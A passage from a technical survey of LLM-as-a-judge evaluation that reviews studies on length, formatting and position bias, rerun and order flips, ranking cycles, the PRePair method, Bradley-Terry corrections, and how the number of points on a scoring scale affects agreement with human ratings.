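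The title refers to judges that are consistent but wrong, such as Qwen 3 8B, which repeated its verdicts almost perfectly but had the strongest position bias. The researchers also argue that percentage agreement makes judges look too good. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain the whole drop, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if the three verdicts were equally common. The percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers.

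Older judges also had low length bias, so the use of newer judges doesn't explain it. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001, yet it flipped 39% of its comparisons in Tripathi and colleagues' wordiness test, which also used MT-Bench. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a similar contrast for several judges. It had judges compare 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long but no better. The table shows how often each judge chose the longer version minus how often it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no preference.

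| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length | Soumik: preference for the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

With only 50 pairs, the standard error is about 0.14, so the last two results may be noise, but the first two are too large for that. Formatting had a stronger influence than length. Four of the five judges had a bias of 0.40 or more towards answers with headings, bullet points and similar formatting over plain text with the same content.

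The prompts may account for part of the difference. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it, while Soumik asked judges to give reasons. No experiment used the same prompt with both measures, so the size of the prompts' effect is unknown.

The difference in measures is a more likely explanation. Norman and colleagues measured whether longer answers win more often, while the other two studies tested whether making an answer longer or wordier helps it win. Suppose the longer answer is better in 40 of 100 pairs. A fair judge would choose it 40 times, but a judge biased towards length might choose it 50 times, and the correlation between length and winning would then be zero. We therefore can't rule out bias from a low correlation unless we know how length relates to quality in those pairs.

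GPT-4o-mini shows the same problem. Its correlation was the highest of the 21, but still only 0.010. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested it on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes adversarial pairs, where one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. On these pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer far more often than it should have. Correcting for length and formatting raised its agreement with the correct verdicts from 58% to 86% on one adversarial group, but barely changed it on ordinary pairs (94% to 93%). The correction was trained on the correct verdicts, so it helps identify the cause of the errors but isn't a ready-made fix.

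The near-zero correlations also need caution because they are surprising. Chen and colleagues found that a simple program using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, could predict 67.4% of human choices on MT-Bench. Judges that usually agree with people would probably share some of these preferences, yet none of the 21 showed a clear correlation with length. The result may also not extend beyond English. In *BabelJudge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's susceptibility to wordiness was 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi.

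### Analysing each answer before comparing

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tried to keep the benefits of comparison while making judges harder to distract. They first examined 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's flaws but gave them too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

In the PRePair method, the judge analyses each answer without seeing the other, then reads both answers with both analyses and chooses a winner. In one case, the task was to give an example of artificial intelligence. One answer listed many uses of AI, and the other described a robotic vacuum cleaner. In an ordinary comparison, GPT-3.5 chose the list because it covered more. With PRePair, it noted that the task called for a single example and chose the answer about the vacuum cleaner.

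The table shows accuracy on LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs and on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Adversarial: separate scores | Adversarial: comparison | Adversarial: PRePair | MT-Bench: separate scores | MT-Bench: comparison | MT-Bench: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
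| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Separate scores did better than comparisons on the adversarial pairs, while comparisons did better on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench result is partly due to ties, because Jeong and colleagues used printed scores there, which tie more often than the expected scores they used on the adversarial pairs. But comparisons also did better against expected scores on a set of ordinary chat answers, by 93.9% to 90.2% for GPT-4o. The better format therefore depends on how often a bad answer looks better than a good one.

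PRePair made GPT-3.5 much more accurate on the adversarial pairs but barely helped GPT-4o. To test whether the judge needed to see the answers separately, the researchers also had it analyse each one in turn with both in view. GPT-3.5's accuracy was then only 37.6%, so hiding the other answer mattered for that model, but it made no difference for GPT-4o.

The method takes three calls instead of one to judge a pair, but developers can reuse each answer's analysis. Comparing every pair among 16 answers therefore takes 136 calls (16 analyses and 120 comparisons) instead of 120.

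A later and broader test supports PRePair mainly for weak judges. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested 15 ways of comparing answers with 25 open models on four datasets. PRePair had the highest average accuracy, 67.9%, against 66.2% for simply asking which answer was better. It gained most on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8%, but on summaries written to specific requirements, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.8%. With the best judge for each method, PRePair ranked only seventh, one percentage point above the simple question. Neither study tested it on confident or flattering rewrites like those of Tripathi and colleagues, so the case for using it against them rests on its results with other kinds of misleading answers.

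## How stable are comparisons when the order changes or the question is repeated?

A judge can be inconsistent even when the answers it compares stay the same. In an order flip, the judge chooses a different answer after the two swap places. In a rerun flip, it gives a different verdict on an identical prompt. In a cycle, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no ranking fits its choices.

Scoring each answer separately rules out two of these problems. There is no second answer to swap, though the order of the options in a rubric can still matter. A single set of scores also can't form a cycle, because numbers can always be sorted. Separate scores can still change on a rerun.

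### Separating preference from position bias

Suppose a judge gives its verdict as a margin in favour of whichever answer comes first. Let q be its preference for answer A over answer B, and b its preference for the first position. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, separate the two by running each comparison in both orders:

margin with A first = q + b

margin with B first = −q + b

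Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the preference q but doesn't change the position bias b, so q is half the difference between the two margins and b is half their sum. If the margins are 1.5 and 0.5, then q = (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 and b = (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0. This judge chose whichever answer came first both times, but it slightly prefers A.

An order flip occurs whenever b is larger than q, ignoring their signs, so close pairs flip most easily. The same bias of 1.0 would not flip a pair with a q of 2, because the margins would be 3 and −1, and A would win both times.

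The method assumes the bias adds the same amount in both orders. Each margin also varies somewhat between reruns, so the estimates for one pair are rough. Gondara and colleagues averaged over 500 answers per judge and found that two judges favoured the second position and a third favoured the first.

### Order flips and rerun flips in the same judges

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured all three kinds of instability. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and the researchers kept nearly all the summaries to about a tenth of the article's length. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders and could not declare ties. The table shows the results when the article came after the summaries. The rerun figures come from repeating the comparisons for 50 of the articles.

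| Judge | Order flips | Rerun flips | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 23.7% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.7% | 4.1% | 0.7% |

GPT-4o-mini was very consistent when the same prompt was repeated, but swapping the order of the summaries reversed nearly half of its verdicts, so a developer who only repeated prompts would overestimate its reliability. GPT-OSS-120b changed its verdicts least often of all the models when the order was swapped, but most often when the same prompt was rerun. The cycle figures cover only groups of three summaries in which every pair had the same winner in both orders. For GPT-5-mini, 127 of 800 groups met that condition.

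Whether a judge favoured the first or second summary depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs. When the article came last, it did so on 7%, and chose whichever came second in both orders on 26%. A measurement of a judge's position bias may therefore not apply to a different prompt.

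Position bias also varies widely between judges on the same task. On the SummEval news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no overall position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference in Claude Haiku 4.5 for whichever summary came second. Swapping the summaries exposed a bias in 908 of Haiku's comparisons. Haiku chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of these, and the first in both orders in one.

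### Repeating exactly the same comparison

Models on commercial servers often give different verdicts when a comparison is repeated at temperature 0, even though that setting should produce the same verdict every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges repeat thousands of comparisons ten times at temperature 0, without changing the model version or the order of the answers. Each comparison paired an answer from one of ten models with a fixed reference answer.

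On ArenaHard, two runs of the same judge disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to 9.7% on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a strong position bias in *BayesJudge*, was the most consistent of the three across reruns, with a rate of only 0.13%, though the tasks were different. Ayyagari suspects that the disagreements come from small numerical differences in how servers process batches of requests, but did not test this.

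Most of the disagreement came from a few comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of all comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These changes in verdict largely cancelled out over 500 prompts, and Gemini's top five contained the same five models in every run. Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less stable, and its top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

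Separate scores were no steadier than comparisons in this experiment. Ayyagari also had the judges score MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10, and checked whether the same model scored higher in each run, counting a move into or out of a tie as a change. The result changed between runs in 5.4% of cases for Gemini and 12.2% for Sonnet 4.5. The prompts and pairs differed from those in the comparisons, so this is not a direct test of the two formats.

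### Yagubyan's coin-flip judges

Yagubyan reported a higher figure, 13.6%, but made the test hard on purpose by choosing pairs of good answers, which scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten on average. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small judges that are now old, each compared a pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The 13.6% is the average flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority verdict on the same task, whereas Ayyagari measured disagreement between two runs. The flip rate varied widely by task. The median task had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each judge.

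This figure includes both flips caused by changing the answer order and flips that would occur if the same prompt were repeated, because Yagubyan shuffled the answers between trials. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of nearly 50%, even with no randomness of its own. The judges also ran at temperature 1, which adds sampling noise. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If Yagubyan kept shuffling the answers in that test, sampling noise probably caused most of GPT-4o-mini's original flips.

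GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan interprets this as a bias towards the first position, but acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have preferred its own writing, since it had written all the A answers.

Yagubyan takes the small gap between GPT-4o-mini's separate scores as a sign that comparisons produce winners when there is little evidence of a real difference. The gap was also small for GPT-4.1-mini, at 0.36 points, and a statistical test found no significant difference for either judge. But that test only compared the two models' overall scores. If A were better on half the tasks and B on the other half, the test would show no difference, even though every pair had a better answer. The small gaps show that the pairs were close, so the 13.6% probably overstates how often these judges would flip on ordinary pairs.

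### Cycles and contradictory rankings

Three answers make three pairs, which have eight possible sets of winners. Two of those sets are cycles, so a judge that picked each winner at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such contradictions in comparisons of chatbot answers from AlpacaEval. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself on 21–23% of prompts, not much less often than coin tosses would. GPT-4 Turbo did so on 4.0% of prompts when the three chatbots differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were closely matched.

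Position bias explains some of these contradictions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than 96% of prompts had at least one pair whose winner depended on the order of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions were also more common on such prompts, but some occurred even when all three pairs had the same winner in both orders. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, for example preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for detail and C to A for style.

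Contradictions of this kind are a problem for benchmarks that rank models by their win rate against one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20% kept the same rank throughout. Closely matched models would sometimes swap places even with a perfectly consistent judge, because each win rate comes from a limited set of prompts.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, a test that measures both order disagreement and contradictory rankings. Thirteen judges compared all 15 pairs among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders and with ties allowed. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. The table shows how often the two orders gave different results and the fewest verdicts, out of 30 per question, that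 would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

| Judge | Order disagreement: easy | Order disagreement: hard | Changes needed: easy | Changes needed: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge in both versions. The paper's abstract gives a figure of nearly a quarter of difficult cases for both Gemini and GPT-5, but only Gemini's results match it. The human figures come from 50 questions. A different person judged each order, so these figures include disagreement between people and can't be fairly compared with one judge's consistency.

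Order disagreement accounts for nearly all the changes needed to make the rankings consistent. On a hard question, Gemini's comparisons needed 4.1 changes. It gave different verdicts in the two orders on 25% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs, and each of those needs at least one change. That leaves only about 0.3 changes for other contradictions, such as cycles. A developer who wants a consistent ranking should deal with order disagreement first. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of this disagreement is random variation that would also appear if the same order were repeated.

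### Do flips between close answers matter?

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that measures like these can make a judge look worse at ranking than it is. In the Bradley-Terry model, two answers of nearly equal strength should each win about half the time, so flips between them are expected. The weaker answer should win 48% of comparisons when the gap in strength is 0.1 but only 5% when the gap is 3, so a flip at the larger gap is strong evidence of an error. Reversing one verdict changes the model's log-likelihood by exactly the gap, which is 0.1 for the close pair and 3 for the distant one. Random flips between close answers also tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Measures such as the flip rate count every pair equally, so the close pairs, which flip most, dominate the result.

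Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with a simulated person on 60% of pairs but made their errors on different pairs. The judges whose errors fell mostly on distant pairs produced much less accurate rankings.

They then had six small judges compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, with each pair shown in both orders. The table shows how often each judge chose the same text both times. Close pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human ratings, and distant pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the judge's Bradley-Terry ranking and the human ratings.

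| Judge and texts | All pairs | Close pairs | Distant pairs | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, readability | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, readability | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 3B, readability | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 14B, readability | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 4B, readability | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 12B, readability | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
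| GPT-5.4 nano, essays | 79% | 74% | 85% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, essays | 73% | 62% | 84% | 0.674 |
| Ministral 3 3B, essays | 78% | 65% | 94% | 0.726 |
| Ministral 3 14B, essays | 83% | 77% | 94% | 0.690 |
| Gemma 3 4B, essays | 34% | 19% | 53% | 0.668 |
| Gemma 3 12B, essays | 84% | 78% | 95% | 0.735 |

Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders on 22% of the readability pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, yet it ranked the texts almost as accurately. Across the 12 results, consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. The correlations for consistency on all pairs (0.56) and on close pairs (0.25) were not statistically significant.

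Twelve results from six judges can reveal only strong relationships, so overall consistency may still have some predictive value. The 0.90 also results partly from how the measures are defined, because the human ratings determine both which pairs are distant and which ranking is correct. Whenever a judge flips on a distant pair, one of its two verdicts must contradict those ratings. Even so, Gemma 3 4B's results show that a high flip rate alone is a poor reason not to use a judge to rank a varied set of texts.

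Close pairs still matter when the answers are all similar, and Brocai and Becker expect them to matter more as judges improve. Leaderboards of the best models involve mostly close pairs, as does best-of-N selection, where one model writes all the answers, as in the hard version of SAGE.

The argument also depends on errors cancelling out, and errors from position bias cancel out only if the order of the answers varies. Suppose two models are equally good, and a judge can't tell their answers apart in 30 of 100 pairs, so it chooses the second answer in all 30. If it splits the other 70 evenly, the model whose answers always come second wins 65 to 35.

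### Remedies and what they cost

Randomising the order needs no extra calls. It turns position bias into noise that mostly averages out over many pairs, but the bias can still decide any single pair. Running both orders doubles the number of calls and cancels the bias within each pair. Xu and colleagues found that for GPT-4 Turbo, using both orders produced 17–44% fewer contradictions than choosing one at random. It didn't help GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose averaged verdicts were often close to 50%.

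Swapping the answers corrects only for position. A preference for long answers applies in either order, so it becomes part of q. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that majority voting over both orders did not correct a bias towards longer answers.

Taking the majority of repeated votes reduces the noise between reruns, but close pairs need many more votes. If a judge chooses A 90% of the time, the majority of three votes will be A 97% of the time. If it chooses A 60% of the time, even 11 votes give A a majority only 75% of the time. In Yagubyan's test, a single vote matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 votes on average. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 votes. Eleven votes on each of 1,000 pairs means 11,000 calls, so it makes sense to start with one call in each order and add votes only where the two disagree. Splitting the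 extra votes evenly between the orders keeps them from reproducing the position bias.

Zarei and colleagues found that letting judges call a tie, rather than making them pick a winner, increased order disagreement in six of eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's disagreement rate rose from 27% to 39%, because it often called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a tie, yet its rate rose from 53% to 70%, so just mentioning the option changed its choices. Xu and colleagues also found that allowing ties increased position bias and contradictions.

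A tie option worked better when the judge first analysed each summary on its own, much as in PRePair. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare the summaries separately on four qualities, such as fluency and factual consistency. Adding both the analyses and the tie option cut disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. But the judges then picked the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, and called a tie in both orders in more than half. The researchers had no human ratings, so they couldn't check whether the tied summaries were equally good.

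A fixed rubric can also reduce order disagreement. In the SAGE experiments, disagreement fell by 16% when the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair. This needs only one extra call per question.

With many answers, a developer can fit one ranking to all the comparisons and estimate position bias at the same time. *DIAL* (2026) adds a separate order term for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

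P(first answer wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_first − s_second + b)))

This is slightly more accurate than averaging the win rates from the two orders. If q is 0.5 and b is 1.0 on this scale, A wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, for an average of 60%. Without the bias, it would win 62%. The average therefore implies a gap of 0.4 instead of 0.5. *OSCAR* (2026) describes the same effect, where leaving position bias out of the model makes the judge appear less sensitive to quality than it is.

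The model can estimate the order term only if the order varies in the data. If a baseline answer always comes first, as in Ayyagari's experiment, the model can't separate the effect of the baseline's quality from the effect of its position. It can still rank the other answers against each other, as long as the bias affects them all equally.

Fitting one ranking also reduces dependence on a single baseline. Xu and colleagues had all 20 models play each other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. After they corrected for answer length, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena was 0.964, compared with 0.950 for AlpacaEval's single baseline. The gain is small for the extra work, since adding a model to a list of 20 means comparing it with every other model on every prompt. Their other method needs fewer comparisons because it chooses each opponent based on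 the results so far. A new model needs only about five opponents, and the rankings were almost as accurate.

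## How many points should a judge's scale have?

Human raters gain little from a scale with more than about seven points, but that limit may come from human memory and attention. In one 2026 experiment, AI judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale, but in another that year, a 0–100 scale did better than a five-point one.

### Agreement with people on three scales

Li and colleagues had six judges and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The researchers averaged each group's scores for each item and measured how closely the two averages matched. They used the absolute-agreement ICC, which counts it as error when one group scores higher on average than the other.

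| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

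The 0–5 scale came first overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–10 scale came first on MT-Bench, and the 0–100 scale on STS-B.

Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, and some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. By a rough calculation, each overall figure has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, which is larger than the gap of 0.013 between 0–5 and 0–100. MT-Bench has only 25 items, so its standard error is about 0.15 and the 0–10 scale's lead there means little. When the researchers reran two judges at other temperatures, Llama's agreement with people on the 0–10 scale moved between 0.69 and 0.75 with no clear trend. That range is wider than the 0.048 gap between the best and worst scales, although averaging six judges removes some of this noise.

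The human raters may also be partly responsible for the weak result for 0–10. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93. The judges' agreement with the men fell by 0.09, and with the women by 0.03. A few men who used the 0–10 scale differently could therefore account for much of the drop.

The choice of judge made a bigger difference than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model that did best on 0–100.

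The judges also agreed with each other much less on subjective tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of their average score was 0.97 for sentence similarity, but 0.63 for MT-Bench and 0.57 for the summaries in SummEval. The students' average reached 0.90 on MT-Bench and 0.93 on SummEval. That is partly because there were twelve students and only six judges, and averaging more raters removes more noise, but six students would still have reached about 0.87 on the summaries. For summaries, the judges agreed with each other most on the 0–10 scale (0.63), where they agreed least with people (0.46). A developer who chooses the scale with the most agreement between judges could therefore choose the one that matches people least.

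### The range and the number of steps

Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. With one decimal place, a 0–5 scale has 51 possible scores and a 0–10 scale has 101, the same number as a 0–100 scale of whole numbers. Their experiment therefore varied the range of scores, not the number of categories, so its result is not evidence for a six-point scale.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) separated the effect of a scale's range from the effect of how many scores it allows. Five recent models rated the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. They used ranges of 3, 5, 11 and 21 points, once with whole numbers only and once with decimals allowed. On a common 0-to-1 scale, switching to a different range moved a text's score by an average of 0.128 with whole numbers only and 0.068 with decimals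 allowed.

Much of the extra movement is probably due to rounding. A text that deserves 0.3 has to get 0 or 0.5 on a three-point scale, but can get exactly 0.3 on an 11-point one. The remaining 0.068 suggests that the range itself affects the score. Some of that may be random variation, because the judges' settings allowed randomness, so a second run on the same scale would probably have moved some scores too. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that ranges with unusual endpoints, such as 3.7 to 4.7, can cause larger shifts.

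Longer scales didn't always match human ratings or labels better. For sentiment, three-point whole-number scales had the lowest correlations with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90, while the best scales reached 0.95. For political leaning, the three-point scales did best. An accuracy score that weights left, centre and right equally fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21 on the whole-number scales. But the reference labels for political leaning had only those three categories, and they described the news outlet rather than the sentence being rated.

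Rounding can also make a longer scale look better than it is. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared ten judges' scores with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people, who used a 1–7 scale. With all scores converted to that scale, the judges' average error on sentiment was 0.41 points when they scored from 1 to 7 and 0.33 when they scored from 0 to 100. On toxicity, the errors were 0.61 and 0.54. A judge limited to whole numbers can't match a human average of 4.4. If the errors are roughly normal, rounding alone would raise an average error of 0.33 to about 0.40, and one of 0.54 to about 0.59, which would account for most of the longer scale's advantage.

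The effect also varied by judge. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of the ten judges on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth when scoring from 0 to 100.

### How many levels does a judge use?

A long scale helps only if the judge uses it. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate summaries from 1 to 100, and most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers. Newer judges can also use only a few of the available scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points. On a set of 15 essays, it gave every essay either 3.5 or 7.5. Its 150 marks averaged 5.03, an ordinary figure that doesn't show how few scores it used.

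Gondara and colleagues measured this on a larger scale. They took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection in which GPT-4 had already scored answers from several models. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) evaluated the answers in five formats:

- accept or reject
- a score from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a comparison with one fixed answer to the same prompt
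- a tournament between all the answers to the same prompt

The judges gave their most likely verdict and didn't write out any reasoning.

The effective number of levels shows how many equally used scores would produce the same number of ties:

effective levels = 1 / (sum of squared score shares)

A score's share is the fraction of answers that receive it. Suppose a judge gives four different scores to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the answers. The squares of these shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the judge is effectively using 1/0.30, or about 3.3, levels. If it gave all four scores equally often, it would effectively be using 4. The sum of squares is the probability that two answers picked at random get the same score.

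The table gives the range across the three judges. The last column shows how often the judge's top choice was also GPT-4's. Choosing at random would agree with GPT-4 36% of the time.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tied top score | Same top choice as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
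| Comparison with a fixed answer | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The 0–100 scale had 7 to 10 effective levels by this formula, and 9 to 12 by a related one that gives more weight to rarely used scores. By either formula, it had two to three times as many effective levels as the five-point scale, though it has about twenty times as many points. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and DeepSeek gave 70% of the answers an 85, 75, 65 or 45.

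The number of different scores a judge uses is a less reliable measure than the effective number of levels, because it depends on how many answers the judge rates. DeepSeek used 37 different scores across all the answers but only 28 on a random third of them, while its effective number of levels stayed at 7.0.

More effective levels don't necessarily mean finer judgment. A judge that picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random would have about 101 effective levels and no validity. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test from the 2024 benchmark ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, GPT-4's ratings formed only three distinct groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. There was no reliable difference in quality between answers it scored 6 and answers it scored 10, so the 2026 project adopted a three-point scale. However, GPT-4 is an old judge, and a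 developer can merge scores later if a test with human ratings shows that some of them are equivalent.

Exact agreement between judges is a poor basis for choosing the number of points, because judges are less likely to match by chance on a longer scale. *PersistBench* (2026) had three judges rate 30 samples on scales of five to ten points and chose five partly because exact agreement was highest there, at 40%, compared with 13% on ten points. The spread between the judges' scores, as a share of the scale, is a fairer comparison, and it differed much less, at 0.073 on five points and 0.088 on ten. With 30 samples, that difference is weak evidence for choosing five points over ten.

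### Ties and two versions of Kendall's correlation

Ties matter most when a developer keeps only the best answer to each prompt, for example to build a training set. If several answers share the top score, the choice between them is random. Accept-or-reject verdicts produced a tie for the top score on more than three-quarters of the prompts in Gondara and colleagues' study.

Kendall's tau-b, the rank correlation that adjusts for ties, can hide this problem. Suppose the correct order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. It gets two pairs right (A over C and B over C) and ties the third. Tau-a, Kendall's correlation without the adjustment, gives:

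tau-a = (2 − 0) / 3 = 0.67

Tau-b reduces the denominator when there are ties. Here the judge separates two pairs and the correct order separates three:

tau-b = (2 − 0) / √(2 × 3) = 0.82

The judge looks better under tau-b, but a developer who used its verdicts would pick A only half the time.

Suppose a second judge scores from 0 to 100 and never gives two answers the same score. It gets all three pairs right on 60% of prompts, for a correlation of 1, and two of the three right on the other 40%, for (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Its average is 0.73 on both measures, since tau-a and tau-b are the same without ties. The accept-or-reject judge therefore does better than the second judge on tau-b (0.82 to 0.73) but worse on tau-a (0.67 to 0.73). The second judge picks the best answer, A, at least 60% of the time, since it always does so when it gets every pair right.

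The same reversal occurred in the experiment. DeepSeek's tau-b fell from 0.55 for accept or reject to 0.53 for 1–5 and 0.52 for 0–100, while its tau-a rose from 0.22 to 0.34 and 0.38. Tau-a is the better guide for choosing the best answer because it gives no credit for a tied pair, and breaking a tie at random picks the better answer only half the time.

These results apply to printed scores. With expected scores, which rarely tie, a 9-point scale did about as well as a 99-point one in Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiment.

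### Position bias in the comparisons

Judgments made in the two comparative formats agreed with GPT-4 less often than those made on the 0–100 scale. But the experiment was not a fair test of the comparative formats, because the researchers ran each comparison in only one order, which let position bias affect the results.

Swapping the order of the answers showed that DeepSeek and Qwen were biased towards the second position by 0.33, on a scale from −2 (the second answer is much better) to 2 (the first is much better). Nemotron was biased towards the first by 0.89, nearly the difference between a tie and "slightly better". The fixed answer was also one of the answers being judged, so each judge saw about 4,000 pairs of identical answers. Qwen correctly called these a tie 99.6% of the time, DeepSeek 95.8% and Nemotron only 42.3%.

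The tournament always put the earlier-listed answer first in each comparison. DeepSeek chose the last of four answers 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron chose the first 67.5% of the time, although list order was almost unrelated to quality. Without position bias, each place in the list would win about 25% of the time. The tournament's many effective levels therefore partly reflected list order.

### Does the format matter after training?

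Gondara and colleagues then tested whether these differences carried over to models trained on the selected answers. They kept DeepSeek's top answer to each prompt, then selected the highest-scoring 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They also made comparison sets by choosing answers at random or by length. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, three times on each set and three times on all the answers, which produced 66 models.

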